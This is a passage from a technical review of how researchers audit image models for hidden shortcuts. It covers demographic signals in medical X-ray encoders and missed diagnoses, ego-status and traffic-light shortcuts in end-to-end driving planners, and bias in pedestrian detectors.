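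The images that activate a latent most strongly can also be unrepresentative. When Meissen and colleagues studied tissue slides, one latent appeared to represent weak staining but activated most strongly on empty slides. They tested the names given to latents by asking a language model to use each name to predict which new images would activate the latent. On tissue slides, names based on the most extreme images had an average F1 score of 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for names based on a random sample from the top 60% of activating images, where guessing would score 50%. Sampling more widely doesn't help when the cue can't be seen in the images.

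A better test is to change the image, for example by saving the same 100 X-rays at two compression levels and looking for latents whose activations change. The activation of a latent for compression should change on most of the images, while that of a latent for a drain should hardly change. Comparing activations with scanner records can reveal other traces, as long as the patients compared have the same diagnosis. Wesp and colleagues' scans came with 138 fields of information, including imaging settings, so an auditor could make this comparison on their latents without first naming the latents.

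### How each shortcut was found

The table separates the original discovery from later recovery by a concept method. Heatmaps alone do not count as a concept method here, because a person still has to recognise the recurring cue.

| Shortcut | How researchers first found it | Recovery by a concept method | Evidence of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital identity in pneumonia models | Testing at another hospital | Heatmaps only, which showed the metal token | Strong: changing each hospital's pneumonia rate changed performance |
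| Chest drain in pneumothorax models | A radiologist's review of mistakes | Partly, by clustering embeddings after the drains were known | Suggestive: AUC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without |
| Surgical ink in a melanoma classifier | Photographing the same lesions with and without ink | Heatmaps only | Strong: false alarms rose from 17 to 58 of 107 |
| Side markers in COVID-19 models | Testing at other hospitals, then heatmaps and generated images | Yes, by generated images; similarity maps found related text in another encoder | Strong: swapping markers changed the predicted odds |
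| Pink tint in skin-lesion classifiers | Dermatologists' descriptions of generated images | Found by this method | Strong: recolouring 20,260 images changed predictions |
| Corner text in chest X-rays | A search of attention heads | Found by this method | Not shown: switching off the heads had no specific effect |
| JPEG and camera traces in photographs | Probes and tests with changed image settings | Not shown | Strong for ordinary photographs; not tested on medical scans |

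## Race, sex and age in medical encoders

A medical encoder can represent a patient's race, sex or age even if nobody trained it to. Showing that this harms patients requires separate evidence for four claims: the trait can be decoded from the embedding, the diagnosis relies on it, that reliance has no medical justification, and some patients get worse results because of it. For example, a probe can easily detect a trait that the diagnostic readout doesn't use, and a model can miss more disease in one group even if it doesn't represent group membership.

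### Reading race, sex and age from scans

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee et al., 2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Performance stayed high on images from other hospitals.

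The researchers then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for networks that used the images. Black patients have higher bone density on average, but networks still identified them with an AUC of about 0.95 after the researchers removed bone-density information from chest X-rays. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also predicted race.

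Damaging the chest X-rays reduced performance but rarely eliminated it.

| Change to the X-ray | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Resolution of 160 × 160 pixels or more | Above 0.95 |
| Resolution of 4 × 4 pixels | Better than chance |
| Added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Covering the areas that heatmaps highlighted | At least 0.67 |
| Keeping one ninth of the image | Almost unchanged in most cases |

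Performance also stayed high when a filter left only fine detail and no recognisable anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues found no single feature that explained the results, so a developer can't hide race by cropping or covering one part of an X-ray.

Race is harder to predict from some other scans. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. Their predictions of race were poor and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) also found age and sex easier to predict than race, but 94% of its patients were White, so the study was a weak test of whether race can be predicted.

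Current general-purpose encoders represent race, sex and age. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained linear probes on embeddings of X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection.

| Encoder | Training images | AUC for age | AUC for race | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
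| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays, including CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

These models can also encode traits that specialists can barely detect. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three radiologists with CheXzero, a chest X-ray model trained on images and their reports. On 480 X-rays, probes on CheXzero's embeddings identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists did slightly better than chance. The first premise is therefore well supported for chest X-rays.

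### Whether the diagnosis relies on the trait

Gichoya and colleagues also found that networks trained to detect disease could predict race when only the last layer was retrained. They concluded that disease models were likely to use racial cues in their decisions. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues showed why this conclusion doesn't follow.

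They repeated the test on CheXpert with several networks. A network trained to detect disease in all patients identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. One trained only on White patients reached 0.79, one trained on ordinary photographs reached 0.78, and one with random weights reached 0.67. The photograph-trained and random networks had learned nothing about disease or race from X-rays, so a high score doesn't show that a disease model has learned to use race.

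The researchers next trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, then identified the main directions in which its embeddings varied. The first direction mostly separated the sexes, the second separated disease from no disease, and the third and fourth mostly reflected race. These directions are perpendicular, so a readout can use the disease direction without using the others. Glocker and colleagues found some statistical association between race and the disease models' outputs, but no strong evidence that the models used race. They warn that their plots could miss weak links.

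Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured reliance more directly, using X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear regression could predict from the characteristic. They then retrained a linear readout to detect each of ten findings:

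linear use = AUC with original embeddings − AUC after subtraction.

The table gives averages across six encoders.

| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Loss of AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read but made almost no difference to the diagnoses. Reliance on a characteristic was much more closely related to how strongly it was associated with the finding in the patients' records than to how easily it could be read. The strength of that association explained about half the variation in linear use.

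This is good evidence that the readouts did not need a linear signal for sex or race, but they could have used other information about either. After the subtraction, a nonlinear probe still identified sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. A nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking of five characteristics, with sex and race at the bottom. A retrained readout could also replace the lost information with something correlated. Because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, a readout could raise the scores of a small group without much effect on the overall AUC.

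### ICON's two brain-scan audits

Rane and colleagues used ICON, their method for dividing a layer's variance among labelled concepts, to audit two models trained on brain MRI scans. Earlier research had found that scans could predict binge drinking in European adolescents. They tested whether this was also true of middle-aged and older participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Their network distinguished binge drinkers from other participants with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

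The audit of the network covered 30 concepts, including sex, body-mass index and scanner settings. The share of variance that ICON attributed to sex grew from layer to layer and was the largest of any concept at the output. Once ICON had accounted for sex, binge drinking explained essentially none of the remaining variance. Linear probes also ranked sex highly, but they gave weight to binge drinking, body-mass index and a history of addiction as well, so their results did not show whether the network had found real signs of drinking in the brain.

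The correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. If both were evenly split, a rule that used only sex would be right (1 + 0.23)/2, or about 61.5%, of the time. The network was therefore no more accurate than it could have been by recognising sex alone. When the researchers retrained it on a subsample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. Some of that drop could come from having fewer training scans, but the drop still strongly supports ICON's result. A network with a different design also relied mainly on sex, which suggests that the shortcut came from the data.

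The second network predicted a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the brain-age gap, the difference between predicted and actual age, can reveal accelerated ageing caused by disease. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the predictions to actual age and less than 1% to all other concepts combined. The probes again ranked many concepts highly, including employment status, sex and household income.

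To find out which method was right, Rane and colleagues tested the five concepts other than age that each method ranked highest, which made eight in all because the lists overlapped. For six of these, they could compare the network's error on unusual groups of participants with its error on matched control groups, and none changed the average error by more than 0.069 years. They also tested whether the predictions still depended on each concept after accounting for age and the other seven. Only scan date, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use, ICON's top three, passed this test. Neither check supported the three concepts that only the probes had ranked highly, although the first check was not possible for one of them, employment status.

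These results make a large shortcut among the listed concepts unlikely. But about 22% of the variance in the predictions remained unexplained, and the brain-age gap depends on the part of a prediction that actual age doesn't explain. A concept that barely affects predicted age could therefore matter more for the gap. Scan date, for example, accounted for 0.4% of the total variance but nearly 2% of the variance not attributed to age.

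### When a trait is medical evidence

A model's reliance on a trait isn't necessarily a fault. Bone density tends to fall with age, so age helps in interpreting an ambiguous X-ray. In an invented example, 10% of 50-year-olds and 40% of 80-year-olds have low bone density, and a particular X-ray pattern is three times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. For a 50-year-old with the pattern, the odds of low bone density are (10/90) × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%. For an 80-year-old they are (40/60) × 3 = 2, a probability of 67%. A model that could not use age would give both patients the same probability, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

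Relying on age in this way could be a fault in another product. If a doctor enters the model's result into a fracture-risk calculator that also uses age, the calculation may count age twice. A model meant to measure bone density should not give an 80-year-old with unusually dense bones a low reading just because the arteries in the image look old.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a test that allows for differences between groups to have both biological and shortcut causes. The auditor trains versions of a model that represent age more or less strongly, and discards those that perform too poorly. If the fairness gap consistently changes with the strength of the representation, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. If it doesn't, the gap probably has another cause.

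Race is harder to justify as evidence. Gichoya and colleagues treat it as a social category and warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. Race can be associated with disease through income or access to care, but these associations may vary by place and over time. Many of the characteristics that mattered most in Kim and colleagues' X-ray study, such as heart failure, have a much clearer medical connection to what the X-ray shows.

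### Missed diagnoses and shared thresholds

The usual measure of harm is underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as reporting a sick patient as healthy, which may leave the patient untreated. The paper found higher rates of underdiagnosis among female, younger, Black and Hispanic patients, and among those insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes.

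Differences between the patients in a test set can cause part of a racial gap in error rates. Glocker and colleagues found that disease models wrongly cleared Black patients more often than average, by 3 percentage points on CheXpert and 5 on MIMIC-CXR. When they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the gap disappeared on CheXpert and shrank greatly on MIMIC-CXR. But the models still missed more cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients.

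A later audit, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), found larger gaps in an encoder pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. It compared groups along the three main directions of variation in the embeddings. Ten of 12 comparisons by sex or race showed significant differences, compared with four of 12 for an ordinary disease network. The audit scored performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This score was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups when detecting pleural effusion, and 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women when identifying X-rays with no finding. The ordinary network had smaller gaps, but its developers had trained all its layers on CheXpert, while the audited encoder stayed frozen. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the extra demographic information caused the gaps.

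In the CheXzero audit, Yang, Liu and colleagues compared the model with radiologists on 666 CheXpert X-rays. CheXzero was about as accurate overall, but its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than the radiologists' for all three findings in the main comparison. On a Spanish collection, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48.

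Error rates can differ between groups even when a model ranks the patients within each group equally well. In this invented example, the two groups have the same pattern of scores, but group B's are all 0.2 higher. The model predicts disease when the score is above 0.55.

| Invented scores | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without the disease | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Patients with the disease | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |
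| False alarms | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Cases detected | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Raising group B's threshold to 0.75 would give both groups the same error rates without any retraining.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found that this pattern is widespread. The study tested 117 chest X-ray models, built on nine public encoders, at the two hospitals with race records. No model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups at either hospital, but false-alarm rates did in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median model had a gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. At Stanford, the gap was 6. The groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases.

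The AUC result doesn't prove that the models rank every group equally well. In Boston, the typical test could reliably detect only AUC differences above about 0.08. The median observed gap between the best and worst group was 0.060, not far above the 0.046 expected by chance alone. Kim and colleagues reported an average racial gap of 0.069 in AUC for the same collection, and much of that could be chance too.

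The differences in false alarms persisted in most models when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age whose X-rays were taken from the same view. They also appeared with encoders pretrained on racially balanced data and one that had random weights. This suggests the differences come at least partly from the patients, labels or readouts, rather than from what encoders learn in pretraining. These results don't rule out reliance on race, because random weights preserve some information about it.

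The evidence that age affects missed diagnoses is stronger. Askari and Golnari removed the linear signal for age, race and sex from embeddings and retrained the readouts. Patients under 40 had a higher underdiagnosis rate than the largest age group, and the gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO. The original readouts had most likely treated youth as a sign of health, which is often correct but harms young people who are ill. However, the researchers removed all three traits together, so they did not isolate the effect of age. The gap between Black and White patients narrowed from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, though not by a statistically clear amount, and hardly changed with RAD-DINO.

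### Why a fix may fail at another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied how demographic information relates to fairness across hospitals. Their 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, describes 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR with different methods and settings. Models whose embeddings predicted a demographic trait more accurately tended to have larger underdiagnosis gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that identified X-rays with no finding, and 0.71 for race in models that detected pleural effusion.

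These correlations are consistent with demographic shortcuts but don't prove that the models used them, because a change in training can affect both the embedding and the fairness gap. Kim and colleagues found no similar relationship between reliance on race and racial gaps across their encoders. They used frozen encoders and compared AUCs, while Yang and colleagues trained whole networks and compared error rates, so both results could be right.

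Several training methods reduced the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy. When ordinary models looked for an enlarged heart, the share of cases they missed differed by about 20 percentage points between two age groups, and some of the corrected models nearly eliminated this difference. But fairer models were often less well calibrated across groups, so a predicted risk of 30% could correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

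Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Accuracy carried over fairly consistently, but fairness did not. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Another model, trained at Stanford, wrongly cleared women and men at nearly equal rates there. When it was tested on X-rays from Boston, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points.

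A developer who can't test at the new hospital has to choose a model using data from the original one. Among models with acceptable accuracy, choosing the one whose embeddings contained the least information about a demographic trait gave smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This rule is useful for traits that should not affect the diagnosis, but it could be harmful where age or sex is real diagnostic evidence.

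### Why concept discovery misses these traits

Discovery methods work best when a concept has a recognisable appearance or location, as a chest drain does. Race in an X-ray seems to have neither. Suppose 100 independent features each differ between two groups by 0.2 standard deviations. A single feature separates the groups with an AUC of Φ(0.2/√2) = 0.56, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is barely better than guessing. A probe that adds up all 100 reaches Φ(2/√2) = 0.92.

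An SAE trained on such embeddings might have many latents that each differ a little between the groups but none that represents race. Turning off any one of them would hardly change a diagnosis. A TopK SAE could also drop many of these signals because they are faint. Even if one latent did represent race, its top images would probably look unremarkable to a radiologist, who can't see race in them.

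Some traits can be spread more widely than others within the same encoder. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examined photographs of people in 42 professions. Gender bias was concentrated in a few attention heads, but switching off the heads that seemed relevant to age had weaker and less consistent effects. An auditor who found the gender heads could wrongly assume that the same search would also locate age bias.

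Using patient records is more reliable, because an auditor can train a probe on all the latents together and compare error rates between groups. But of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. An auditor with only the other four could not measure a racial gap, and a discovery method would probably not reveal one.

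## Correlations learned by driving models

Shortcuts in driving more often involve another event on the road or the car's own motion, which the model needs to know about for other reasons, whereas a shortcut in an X-ray is often something an auditor could paint over, such as a side marker or a line of text. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from earlier research in which a model trained to imitate a driver may rely on the brake indicator light, although the light comes on because the driver is braking. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including copying the human driver's previous action and depending on the target point that the car is heading for.

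### How a planner chooses a trajectory

An end-to-end driving model, or planner, takes in camera images and the car's ego status (its speed, acceleration and navigation command) and produces a trajectory, the car's path for the next few seconds. Many planners score a large number of candidate trajectories and choose the best one. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such planner, GTRS, which scores 8,192 fixed trajectories and 100 that it generates for the current scene. The planner in *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller set. It proposes trajectories, gathers image features from around the positions where each would put the car, and adjusts the trajectories. It repeats this process before scoring them.

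Both planners learn to predict scores from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recorded drives. The planner commits to one four-second trajectory, and a simulator moves the car along it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The basic score is

score = N × D × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12,

where N is 0 if the car causes a collision and D is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Progress is the distance covered as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover.

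Because N and D multiply everything else, the formula rewards caution. As an invented example, suppose a fast trajectory scores 0.9 for progress and a slow one 0.5, and both get full marks for time to collision and comfort. If both stay on the road, the fast one scores 0.96 overall and the slow one 0.79. But if the fast one has more than about a 17% chance of leaving the road and the slow one has none, the slow one has the higher expected score.

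### Driving by speed and route alone

The best-known shortcut in these models is ego status. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, using nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Researchers usually score planners on nuScenes by the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. A small network given only ego status had an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a planner that also used cameras.

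One reason is that 73.9% of the data shows the car going straight, so continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the driver did. The team then changed VAD's inputs one at a time to see which ones the model relied on.

| Input to VAD | Average error |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m |
| True images, speed halved | 3.19 m |
| True images, speed set to 100 m/s | 208 m |

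The test with blank images is more informative. A planner should respond to its own speed, since a car at 50 km/h will be farther along in three seconds than one at 25 km/h, so a large error after a false speed reading is not in itself a fault. A planner without usable images should do much worse, but VAD did only slightly worse on the distance measure. With blank images, however, the share of planned paths that crossed a kerb rose from 2.47% to 3.71%, and the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, so VAD was using information from its cameras in ways that the distance measure mostly didn't capture.

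Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, call this behaviour driving by inertia. They blame designs that mix ego status into the image features early. Their planner makes one plan from features that exclude ego status and another from features that include it, then combines the two.

NAVSIM's designers tried to prevent the shortcut by filtering out easy scenes and replacing the distance measure with the score above. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how well this worked by replacing the camera input of an existing planner, DrivoR, with stored embeddings from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These embeddings can show where the road and the crossings are, but not where other cars are now or whether a light is red. The table also includes Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the planner drives a whole route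 and receives new images after every step.

| Input to DrivoR | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and ego status | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, a planner that could not see the traffic came within 3 points of one that could. Löwens and colleagues give two explanations. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the recorded speed and acceleration show it, and the planner only has to keep braking for four seconds. The planner with memories also drove more slowly, which leaves less time for anything to go wrong. Neither effect helps as much on Bench2Drive, where each route starts from a standstill and lasts much longer.

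This experiment shows that NAVSIM allows the shortcut, but not that camera-based planners take it. DrivoR with cameras may well react to traffic in ways that the benchmark hardly rewards.

### A car ahead and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used SAEs to examine the internals of two planners, GTRS and iPad, in *Driving the Wrong Way*. They placed each SAE just before the scoring stage, where the planner has one embedding for each candidate trajectory. The same street can therefore activate different latents depending on whether the trajectory goes straight or turns left.

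Motzkus and Bernhard compared 12 SAEs on GTRS and chose a TopK design with 256 latents, of which 64 can be active at once. It explained 99.5% of the variance in the embeddings. It also did well on two tests of how clearly the latents represented ego status, whose true values were known. Archetypal SAEs, which are meant to be stable between training runs, did badly. Inserting one lowered the GTRS driving score from 0.524 to 0.151. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that these SAEs memorised individual drives, since NAVSIM contains many frames from each one.

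Researchers named the latents by grouping those that tended to be active together and looking at the images that activated each group most. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, and several latents responded to cars in front that differed in distance, type and colour.

GTRS has a separate output, called a head, for each part of the score, such as progress or traffic-light compliance. This makes it possible to trace which latents affect which part, a procedure known as circuit analysis. The researchers first estimated every latent's influence from gradients. For the strongest candidates, they then replaced the latent's activation with its average and measured

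influence = average of |head's score − head's score after the replacement|.

If the replacement lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.84 in one scene and raises it from 0.70 to 0.76 in another (invented numbers), the influence is 0.06. The influence measures only strength, so they took the direction from the gradient estimate. Finally, they kept only the links above a set fraction of the strongest link to the same head.

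The "car ahead" latents affected every head. Most of these links make sense, because a car in front limits progress and can be hit. On trajectories that would probably hit the car, the same latents affected the collision heads much more strongly, as they should. Latent 58's effect on traffic-light compliance was surprising. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute it to a correlation in the data, where a close car in front often means both cars are near an intersection or a traffic light.

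This explanation is plausible but unproven. The analysis used only the ten images that activated each latent most, and its rule for keeping links leaves every head with at least one, however weak. A car ahead can also be fair evidence, because a driver who stops behind a stationary car can't run the light, whatever its colour. The correlation would be dangerous if the planner followed another car through a light that had just turned red. An auditor could test for this by changing the light and the car separately in the same image, which Motzkus and Bernhard did not do.

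In iPad, they found that removing the rear camera's image did not change the latents' activations and that there was no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera. iPad gathers image features around its candidate trajectories, which mostly lie ahead of the car, so its design may be partly responsible. The benchmark may also contribute, because its recorded traffic does not react to the car. A planner that ignores the rear view could change lanes into the path of a faster vehicle. An auditor could find this fault without an SAE by blanking one camera at a time and comparing the planned trajectories.

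### What removing three latents changed

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three latents to zero. They chose latent 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and latents 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. The overall score in the table is a newer version of the NAVSIM score, with extra penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights.

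| Measure | SAE unchanged | Three latents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Stays in drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The overall score also beat the 0.524 that GTRS achieved without an SAE. This is a large gain for a change that requires no retraining, but there is little evidence that it came from removing a shortcut. The three latents do not include latent 58, and the paper does not name the concepts they represent. Traffic-light compliance was already almost perfect, so the experiment could not have shown whether the planner had stopped using the car ahead to judge the light.

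Greater caution would explain most of the results in the table. Before the change, the planner left the drivable area in about a quarter of cases. This is well above 17%, the rate at which the slower trajectory in the earlier example becomes the better choice. In the basic formula, losing 0.10 of progress lowers the score by at most 0.042 points, while leaving the drivable area reduces it to zero. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the altered planner as more conservative, and their example images show moderate trajectories that stay in the lane replacing ambitious ones. The blind planner in *Driving on Memory* also avoided penalties by driving slowly.

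A safer planner is still an improvement, and caution may be what GTRS lacked. But a developer might get the same result without an SAE by favouring slower trajectories. Comparing the two methods at equal progress would show whether the three latents did anything more specific than slow the planner down.

Choosing latents for their negative influence is also questionable, because negative influence is not a sign of a fault. A latent for an obstacle in the road should lower several scores. Removing such a latent would probably have made the planner more reckless, but it became less reckless, which suggests that latent 177 represents something else. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report testing the latents on different scenes from those used to choose them, so the gain may be smaller on new scenes. They also don't report a comparison with removing three random latents.

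That comparison matters because the SAE itself affects the score. Among the five TopK SAEs they tested on GTRS, which all explained at least 96% of the variance, the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 with no latents removed. The best scored 0.028 higher than GTRS without an SAE. Small reconstruction errors can evidently change the score by more than the 0.096 gained from removing the latents.

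The SAE may have caused some of the errors that removing the latents corrected. Li, Yao and colleagues report that their versions of GTRS stayed in the drivable area 89% to 99% of the time on a difficult NAVSIM test, compared with 75% in Motzkus and Bernhard's test before they removed the latents. The two tests may use different scenes, and Motzkus and Bernhard give no figure for GTRS without the SAE.

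### Route intent and edited traffic lights

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) similarly studied a planner they had built, which uses a single front camera. A vector called the query starts with only the route intent (left, right or straight) and four seconds of past motion, then collects information from the image over four layers. The planner turns the final query into 50 candidate trajectories and scores them. The SAE has 384 latents, of which 24 can be active at once.

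The researchers linked latents that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four groups. Two were most active when the car was going straight, one at low speed and one at high speed. The other two corresponded to left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, although the grouping had not used intent labels.

Intent is one of the planner's inputs, so the SAE recovered something that the researchers had put into the query at the start. Always guessing "straight" would also be right in roughly 80% to 90% of scenes. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, and these figures can average 98.3% only if about that share of scenes is straight. The result is a useful check that the SAE preserves known information, but it doesn't show that the SAE can find an unknown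 correlation.

To measure how much the latents depend on the image, the team ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three intents and two histories, one stationary and one moving at about 6 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the variance in the latents each input explained.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with intent or history | 18.5% |
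| Intent alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Intent and past motion in combination | 16.9% |

The image therefore plays some part in about a third of the variance, and the other two-thirds depends only on where the car is meant to go and how it was moving. This resembles the ego-status shortcut, but the shares depend on the inputs chosen for the test. The test compared a stationary car with a moving one, and a smaller difference in speed would have given past motion a smaller share. Variance in the latents also doesn't measure how much each input affects the chosen trajectory.

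To test this directly, the researchers used an image-editing model to change one thing in a scene while keeping intent and past motion the same, producing 615 edited images. In one example, turning a green light red strongly changed a few latents and changed the planned trajectory from driving on to a full stop. In another scene, adding a stop sign shortened the trajectory. The planner responds to lights and signs in at least some scenes, but in one of the published failures, adding a clearly visible stop sign barely changed the plan.

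The researchers then checked whether the latents that respond to such edits also control braking. They increased one latent at a time and measured the change in braking. The direction of this change matched the latent's response to the edit in 61% of cases, against about 50% by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. A latent's response to a light turning red therefore poorly predicts whether it makes this planner stop. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that the link is moderate and that they tested single plans, without letting the planner drive.

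### Objects that should not matter

CADET audits individual objects instead of concepts. It removes each detected object from the planner's input to the planning stage and measures how much the trajectory changes. It also estimates from the object's position, speed and type whether it could physically affect the car. An object counts as suspicious if the product

influence × (1 − physical relevance)

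is high. A parked van well off the road with an influence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.1 scores 0.81 (invented numbers). A car directly ahead is never flagged, because CADET sets the score to zero for any object with high relevance.

Guo, Chen and colleagues applied this to SparseDrive, a public planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. On average, relevant objects had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by an average of 4.8%, about as much as the average relevant object (4.6%). This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it compares the most influential of several dozen irrelevant objects with an average relevant one. Still, the planner evidently gives some weight to objects it could safely ignore.

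Geometry is also an imperfect measure of relevance. Cars stopped in the next lane may be relevant because they are waiting for a pedestrian whom the planner can't see yet. CADET also protects any car directly ahead, so it would miss the correlation that Motzkus and Bernhard suspect, in which a relevant object influences the wrong part of the decision.

### Deployed cars and missed pedestrians

GTRS, iPad, SparseDrive and the single-camera planner are all research models, and none of these audits covers a vehicle in public service. Gagvani and colleagues note that companies such as Wayve are already putting learned end-to-end planners on public streets. An outside auditor would need such a planner's internal activations to train an SAE, but could test its behaviour without them.

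Audits of pedestrian detectors compare how often a detector misses people in different groups. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets labelled for age, gender and skin tone. The detectors were significantly worse at detecting children than adults. At night, their performance also differed significantly by gender. Overall, they performed similarly on people with lighter and darker skin.

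Other research has found different results for skin tone. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites an earlier study in which detectors missed people with darker skin more often, and one that also found more misses for children. The results may differ because the studies used different detectors or images, so neither result necessarily holds for a particular car.

These audits measure a harm directly, but they don't identify the concept behind it. Children might be harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels, because they are rare in the training data or because the detector relies on adult body proportions. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tests the first possibility by checking whether gaps between groups persist among pedestrians of similar height in the image. It also examines pose and hidden joints, such as hips and ankles. If a gap remains among pedestrians of similar height, a developer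 could use a concept method to look for the cause, then edit the suspected cue in the image to see whether the detector's misses change.

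## Harmful imagery in content moderation

Online platforms use image encoders to help decide which pictures to block or hide. An auditor might test whether the encoder represents harmful content, or whether the filter built on it flags harmless pictures because of a correlated cue, such as bare skin or a woman's face. An encoder may represent violence and nudity well while the filter still flags ordinary photographs of women.

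### Harmful concepts inside CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues found individual neurons in CLIP that responded to the same subject, such as Spider-Man, in photographs, drawings and written words. A neuron for the Middle East was also associated with terrorism, a prejudiced link that the encoder had learned.

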